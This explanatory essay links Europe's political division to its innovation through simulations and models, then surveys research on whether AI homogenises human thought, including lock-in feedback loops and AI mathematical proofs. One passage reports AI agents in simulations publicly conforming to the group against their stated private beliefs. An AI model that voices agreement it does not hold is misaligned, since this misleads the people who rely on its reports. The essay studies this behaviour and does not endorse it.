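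Europe also needed people who could turn ideas into machines. Leonardo da Vinci's designs stayed on paper largely because the necessary workmanship and materials didn't exist. By the eighteenth century, craftsmen had become far more skilled. The real price of watches fell by an average of 1.3% a year between 1685 and 1810, or about 80% overall, which Mokyr attributes to practice and a finer division of labour. Skills, like ideas, spread through contact, as many young craftsmen moved from one master to another.

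### Why Europe stayed divided

Political division and progress might have gone together because progress caused division. For example, trade made small states such as Venice rich enough to defend themselves. Geography offers a partial check, since the mountains and fertile plains existed before either. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation to test whether geography alone could produce a united China and a divided Europe.

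The model divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 km, or about a day's walk. In 1000 BCE every hexagon is an independent state. The simulation then runs in five-year steps until 1500. At each step a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, more often where the land is fertile. If different states own the two hexagons, they go to war, and a winner takes the loser's hexagon. Hexagons on a border can also break away, especially from states with long frontiers.

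If two states have total farm output *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, the first wins a war with probability

*Y*₁ / [(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂) × (1 + *d*)]

where *d* measures how much rugged land, heat or cold hinders an army. On easy ground *d* is 0, and a state with three times its rival's output wins 75% of wars and loses 25%. In very rugged country, where *d* is 2, it wins 25% and loses about 8%, and the other two-thirds end in stalemate.

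Over 30 simulation runs, China consistently united while Europe stayed divided. The measure of unity is the sum of each state's squared share of the territory, which is 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal ones. By 1500 China's score was close to 1 and Europe's was about 0.2. China still united first when only the physical obstacles or only the differences in fertility were removed, but the two regions united at a similar pace when both were removed. China has a large fertile plain in the north, from which one state could overpower the rest, while Europe's best land is more scattered.

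The model also makes some clear mistakes. It doesn't produce anything like the full Roman Empire, even if Rome gets better harvests and a stronger army. Its simplest version produces large states in Argentina and the eastern United States before 1500, because it assumes that people there could already grow maize. In *The Great Escape*, Peter Turchin (2020), who uses mathematical models to study history, points out that only one of the 49 unifications of China in a 2020 draft began near Xi'an, historically the most common starting point. The published version does include unifications that start in that region once it accounts for local soils and nearby grasslands.

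The simulation leaves out alliances, new weapons and the effect of prosperity on military power. It also contains no inventions. Its results make it more plausible that Europe's division came before its progress, but they don't show whether one caused the other.

### Low taxes and sudden collapse

Threats from outside may also have shaped the two regions. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) argues that mounted nomads repeatedly attacked China from the north, and that a small state on that frontier would have struggled to resist them alone. Europe faced weaker attacks from several directions, which were hard to defend against from one distant capital. Ko, Koyama and Sng found that each extra nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance that China was united in the long run.

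Political unity had advantages. An empire with no comparable neighbours can spend less on its army and keep taxes low. In 1750, tax revenue per person was about 12 grams of silver in China, or 6% of the cost of bare subsistence, and about 58 grams in Europe, or 27%. Ko and colleagues think lower taxes helped China's population and economy grow faster in peacetime.

But when a united empire's defences failed, the whole country suffered. Ko and colleagues count five wars before 1750 that killed more than 5 million people in China, and two in Europe. During the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century, China lost about 30 million people, roughly a third of its population. Most technical knowledge existed only in people's heads, so such a disaster could also destroy skills that had taken generations to develop.

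Suppose a united region grows by 0.3% a year but loses a third of its people every 200 years, while a divided region grows by 0.15% a year and never collapses. After 1,000 years, the united region has 2.6 times its original population and the divided one has 4.5 times. If the collapses came every 400 years instead, the united region would be ahead, with 8.9 times its original population. The benefit of division therefore depends on how often disasters strike and how far they spread. Estimates of premodern populations are rough, and Ko and colleagues only conjecture that population collapses kept China from industrialising.

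### Only one industrial revolution

Political division harmed Europe badly. The French religious wars and the Thirty Years War ruined prosperous regions, and soldiers spread disease. Constant fighting also led Europeans to develop better weapons, which they used to conquer and enslave people on other continents. Scheidel acknowledges that fragmentation "caused a lot of suffering" in Europe and around the world.

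The benefits took a very long time to appear. Many parts of western Europe lagged behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries after Rome fell. China was the most economically developed region for much of recorded history, and Ko and colleagues quote the economic historian Eric Jones's view that it nearly industrialised in the fourteenth century. Someone comparing the two regions in 1100 might reasonably have decided that unity worked better.

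China's history lends some support to the argument for division. The country was united for only about 1,000 of the 1,800 years before 1800, so historians can compare its united and divided periods. Turchin cites research that found gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when China was divided and hardly at all when it was united. The centuries of rivalry before the first unification in 221 BCE also produced many competing schools of philosophy.

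However, other divided regions did not industrialise first. Southeast Asia and southern India also lacked a succession of large empires. The city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy grew rich, but they attracted powerful neighbours and eventually couldn't afford to defend themselves. Koyama suggests that Europe was unusual because its states were medium-sized. Based on Mokyr's argument, a scholarly community that crossed borders may be another condition. Each extra condition makes the theory fit the past better, but leaves fewer cases to test it on.

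The first industrial revolution began in politically divided Europe, but this is only weak evidence that division speeds up progress. Suppose there were eight comparable regions, four divided and four united. If division made no difference, the first industrial revolution would still have had a 50% chance of beginning in a divided region. Even if the theory that division helps made that outcome certain, seeing it would only double the odds in the theory's favour, raising 50% confidence to 67%. Countries that industrialised later add little evidence, because they could copy the first. Europe also had other possible advantages, including England's coal and a shorter route to the Americas.

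Turchin finds Scheidel's case persuasive all the same, partly because it draws on several regions and periods. Koyama finds it fairly persuasive too, but says that nobody can yet measure how much division mattered. Both want more systematic comparisons with places other than Europe and China.

### What Tasmania lost

Separation can also go too far. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), its people lost a series of valuable skills and technologies over the next 8,000 years or so. These probably included bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs.

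In the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or insight. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will surpass the teacher and become the next person to copy. Average skill rises only if the number of people who learn from each other is greater than

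*N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

where *α* measures how far a typical learner falls short and *β* measures how much learners' results vary. For a simple skill with *α*/*β* = 5, about 83 people are enough. A difficult skill with *α*/*β* = 10 needs about 12,400. An isolated group of 4,000 would therefore keep the simple skill and slowly lose the difficult one. Small societies also have fewer inventors and can lose a skill by pure chance, as Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger explain in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009).

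Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) reject this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that such models link population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Henrich's result depends heavily on people finding and copying the best person. If children learn mainly from their parents, living in a larger group helps them much less. People may also give up a tool because they no longer need it. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for any exact minimum population size, though Henrich's argument still gives small groups a good reason to keep in touch with others.

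### When distance no longer protects anyone

Premodern rulers needed a great deal of manpower and supplies to control distant places. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier needed one porter to carry supplies on an 18-day march and three on a 31-day march. These demands helped keep Europe divided without anyone having to agree to it. Modern governments can send orders instantly and fire missiles over mountains, so keeping the world divided now depends much more on treaties and deterrence.

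Modern communication has made the shared discussion that Mokyr describes very easy, because researchers can read foreign work on the day it appears. But it may also lead governments to copy each other's decisions. On questions such as paying organ donors, nearly all of the world's roughly 200 countries have the same law, so they provide little more variety than a single empire would.

AGI would change other parts of the argument. Knowledge stored in computers could survive a disaster that killed most of the experts, if the computers survived too. AI workers could also give a small country as many learners as a large one. In Henrich's model, however, a larger group helps only because its members get different results, so a million identical copies of an AI that all made the same attempt would be no more useful than one.

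A divided world might also have less time to benefit from its variety. About 1,000 years passed between the fall of Rome and Europe's rapid development after 1500. If AI compressed centuries of research into a few years, one country could take over before its rivals had tried anything very different. Early modern Europe also survived its many wars because no state then had a weapon that could destroy the whole continent, whereas several states do now.

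## Is AI making thought more uniform?

Borders do little to keep ideas varied if people on both sides ask the same few AI systems for answers. In 2021, before chatbots became common, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can make worse hiring decisions overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even one more accurate than any single firm's own judgement. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who got ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike.

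AI can make people's wording more alike without making their ideas more alike, and it can make both more alike without changing what people value. Most measurements so far concern wording and ideas rather than values.

### How similar AI answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot. They chose 100 of them and had more than 70 language models answer each one 50 times, at settings that make the output fairly random. They converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

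When one model answered the same question 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models to the same question had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

These figures make the convergence look larger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format. In the original data, answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less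 than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that this kind of similarity also depends on how long the texts are.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas directly instead of using embeddings. They had a language model record what time was compared to in 750 metaphors from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 when they excluded answers that offered several metaphors to choose from or none. That is narrow, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows whether 750 people would have given a wider range of comparisons. The researchers collected a few human answers to find out, but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

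### Ideas that AI leaves out

In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI on college admissions essays, a problem-solving test and a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They scored each answer by how far it departed from the common clusters of answers. Most suggested uses for a brick, for example, involve building something or weighing something down, and grinding it up to make dye falls outside these clusters. People scored well above AI in all three tasks, and combining answers from 66 different models did not close the gap.

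Human answers that were less like AI's did at least as well as those more like AI's on all nine measures of quality, originality or academic success, so the ideas that AI missed were not bad ones. Applicants whose essays were least like AI's also had slightly higher test scores and college grades.

AI answers could score well for creativity without adding anything new. People's answers tended to get higher creativity scores when they widened the range of ideas. For AI answers, this link was weak, absent or reversed, apparently because varied wording can make a familiar idea look original. Judging texts one at a time can therefore miss a loss of variety. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the same risk in science, where each AI-generated proposal may look novel while the community's pool of proposals shrinks.

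Better instructions seem to change wording more than ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers spread over nearly three times as many dimensions of the embedding space, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research in which collections of AI texts added new content more slowly than collections of human texts, even when researchers adjusted the prompts to encourage variety.

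Mixing models makes answers somewhat more varied. With ordinary prompts, the combined answers of 15 models covered about 2.5 times as many dimensions as one model's answers, although part of that increase comes from having 15 times as many answers.

Training can make a language model's ideas more varied. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model that its developers trained to propose original research. The effective number of research approaches it used rose from about 5.2 to 6.6 out of a possible seven. Language models can therefore become less uniform if developers care enough about variety to train for it. Ordinary training may reduce variety. Jiang and colleagues found that the scores programs give answers during training match people's ratings less well when several answers are about equally good, so one answer can score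 higher than others that people would also accept.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a study in which the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics, probably because the models had learned from much of the same text. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. Asking the second model will catch nine in ten of the first one's mistakes if their errors are independent, but fewer than two in ten if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

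### What has changed in science

The wording of scientific papers has changed considerably, but their topics have changed little. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged in use after 2022, including "underscore", and 199 declined, including "good". *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that, across more than 600,000 abstracts, words have become longer and readability scores have worsened. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts from outside science, in which AI made the writing more uniform but left its core content the same.

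Topics changed much less. In physics and mathematics, Bekkerman and colleagues found that two randomly chosen papers differed about as much in 2025 as in 2015. Computer science papers became more alike, but this trend began before 2022. Biomedical papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of the convergence disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' roles. However, two randomly chosen papers hardly overlap to begin with, so this measure could miss a modest narrowing of topics.

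*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41,298,433 papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, of which 310,957 (0.75%) used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But samples of AI papers were less varied than samples of other papers, occupying a region of an embedding space with a 4.63% smaller diameter. This difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that built on the same non-AI paper.

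This is probably because AI needs data, so scientists who use it gather around topics where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues compare them to climbers who all take the same route up one popular mountain. On a rugged landscape, that mountain may not be the highest. But the 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science before and after AI. AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so the range of science as a whole may not have narrowed. Most of the AI in the study also predated chatbots, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

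AI can also supply data that neglected topics lack. In 2021 scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on those whose structures were already known. They have not yet seen a similar shift in early drug development.

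Individual scientists have broadened their work since 2022, according to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), though this is partly because of which scientists chose to use AI. Scientists can become more alike as a group even as each works on more topics, just as trade can bring new music to two societies and leave both with the same mixture.

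Whether AI makes thought more or less uniform may also depend on how capable it is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. In these models, only highly capable AI leads them to pursue more novel research. If Gans is right, studies of older AI could be a poor guide to the effects of later systems.

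### A feedback loop between users and models

AI also learns from the people it influences. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that false beliefs could eventually become entrenched in a whole population if chatbots pick up opinions from users, repeat them to other users, and then learn from what those users write next. This could happen without anyone planning it, unlike the lock-in that an AGI institution might enforce.

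In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate. The AI has based that estimate on what the users reported, but each user treats it as independent evidence, so users count their own opinions twice. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's reported belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's, the group never settles on the truth when

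(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks on each trip round the loop. If it is 0.9, an initial amount of confidence shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten trips, and new measurements eventually correct any mistake. If it is 1.1, the same confidence grows 2.6-fold in ten trips and keeps compounding, while evidence from new measurements accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1.

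The threshold is this low because every additional user makes the AI more confident. If its developers instead limited the combined weight of all 100 users to 1, λ₁ would be 0.01, and the loop would run away only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Real users can also check facts, and AI can learn from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues leave open how these two factors would interact with the loop.

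They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an AI "authority" whose view was based on theirs, then updated their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near an extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same model played every person and the authority, so the result may reflect that model's tendencies more than human ones.

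Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 chatbot conversations by 167,062 real users over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. This variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model version changes they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, new versions had a negative effect on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

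This is weak evidence for the loop. People may bring different tasks to a new version, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. Questions to a chatbot also show what people want help with, which may differ from what they believe.

The evidence that AI can influence opinions is more direct. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote with an AI that favoured one side of a debate, and both their arguments and their reported attitudes shifted. In another experiment, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. But most such studies cover single sessions or limited samples, so they can't show how long the effects last.

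### Groups of AI agents

AI systems also influence each other in groups. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers gave AI agents private beliefs and let them interact. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, agents publicly went along with the group against those beliefs at rates of 64 to 94%. This is another reason to doubt that simulated people can show how quickly real people would converge.

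More contact can make such groups less reliable. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which seven agents agreed faster when they had more connections, but were also more likely to agree confidently on a wrong answer. The same trade-off appeared in Zollman's simulations of scientists. The review also mentions groups in which a minority overturned a shared convention, so convergence need not be permanent.

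Giving copies of one model different roles may produce less variety than it appears to. According to *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), agents told to argue for a particular perspective tend to drift back towards the model's own biases. In one experiment the paper cites, agents allocating funds kept more variety when they could form opinions freely than when they chose from a list.

### New ideas in mathematics

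AI systems that repeat each other's metaphors can still produce ideas that no human has had. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is extremely hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either code she compared it with. A code here is a way of writing information so that checking a small sample of it can reveal errors. The release also included a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers, which used a completely different approach from earlier record-holding methods.

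Strange ideas have an unusually good chance of succeeding in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not, and computers can often check it. An AI can therefore succeed with a construction that looks absurd to everyone. Mottos and marriage norms have no comparable test, so an AI that learns from people's ratings has more reason to stay close to what they already like.

Originality also differs from variety. If every company's AI discovered the same bizarre code, mathematics would gain one new idea rather than many. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the question of whether P equals NP. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that the proofs established different bounds. But both companies had aimed at the same well-known target. People can also be drawn to the same targets.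 Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone because of rumours about the AI proof.

New ideas add little to human thought until people understand them. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs. Moshkovitz expected people to have a lot to learn from them.

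### What would make a present trend last

A population can be uniform at any one time and still change quickly. Scientists' use of the word "delve" rose rapidly after 2022, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to newer models and growing awareness of low-quality AI writing. Uniformity would last only if successive generations of AI left out the same things. Moon and colleagues cite evidence that recent models are becoming more alike, and suggest that each round of training on AI-written text could remove more unusual ideas.

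A steady loss of ideas matters much less if new ones keep appearing. Suppose a society has 100 ways of thinking about some question and loses 2% of them each year. If no new ones appear, it has about 13 left after a century and fewer than two after 200 years. If people and AI add one new way each year, the number settles at 50. Studies that compare human and AI answers at a single point in time don't measure how quickly ways of thinking are lost or added.

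Uniformity can also be self-correcting, because an applicant whose essay resembles everyone else's has a reason to write a different one. The same incentive exists in fiction and research, where people compete to stand out, but it is much weaker for norms that a whole society has to share.

A narrowing of values would be the hardest to reverse, because people use their values to decide what the next AI should be like. If most users and developers came to want the same things, fewer of them would object to an AI that offered nothing else. Competition among AI companies would make this less likely, but only if their systems really differed. Systems that all learned from the same text might give much the same advice.
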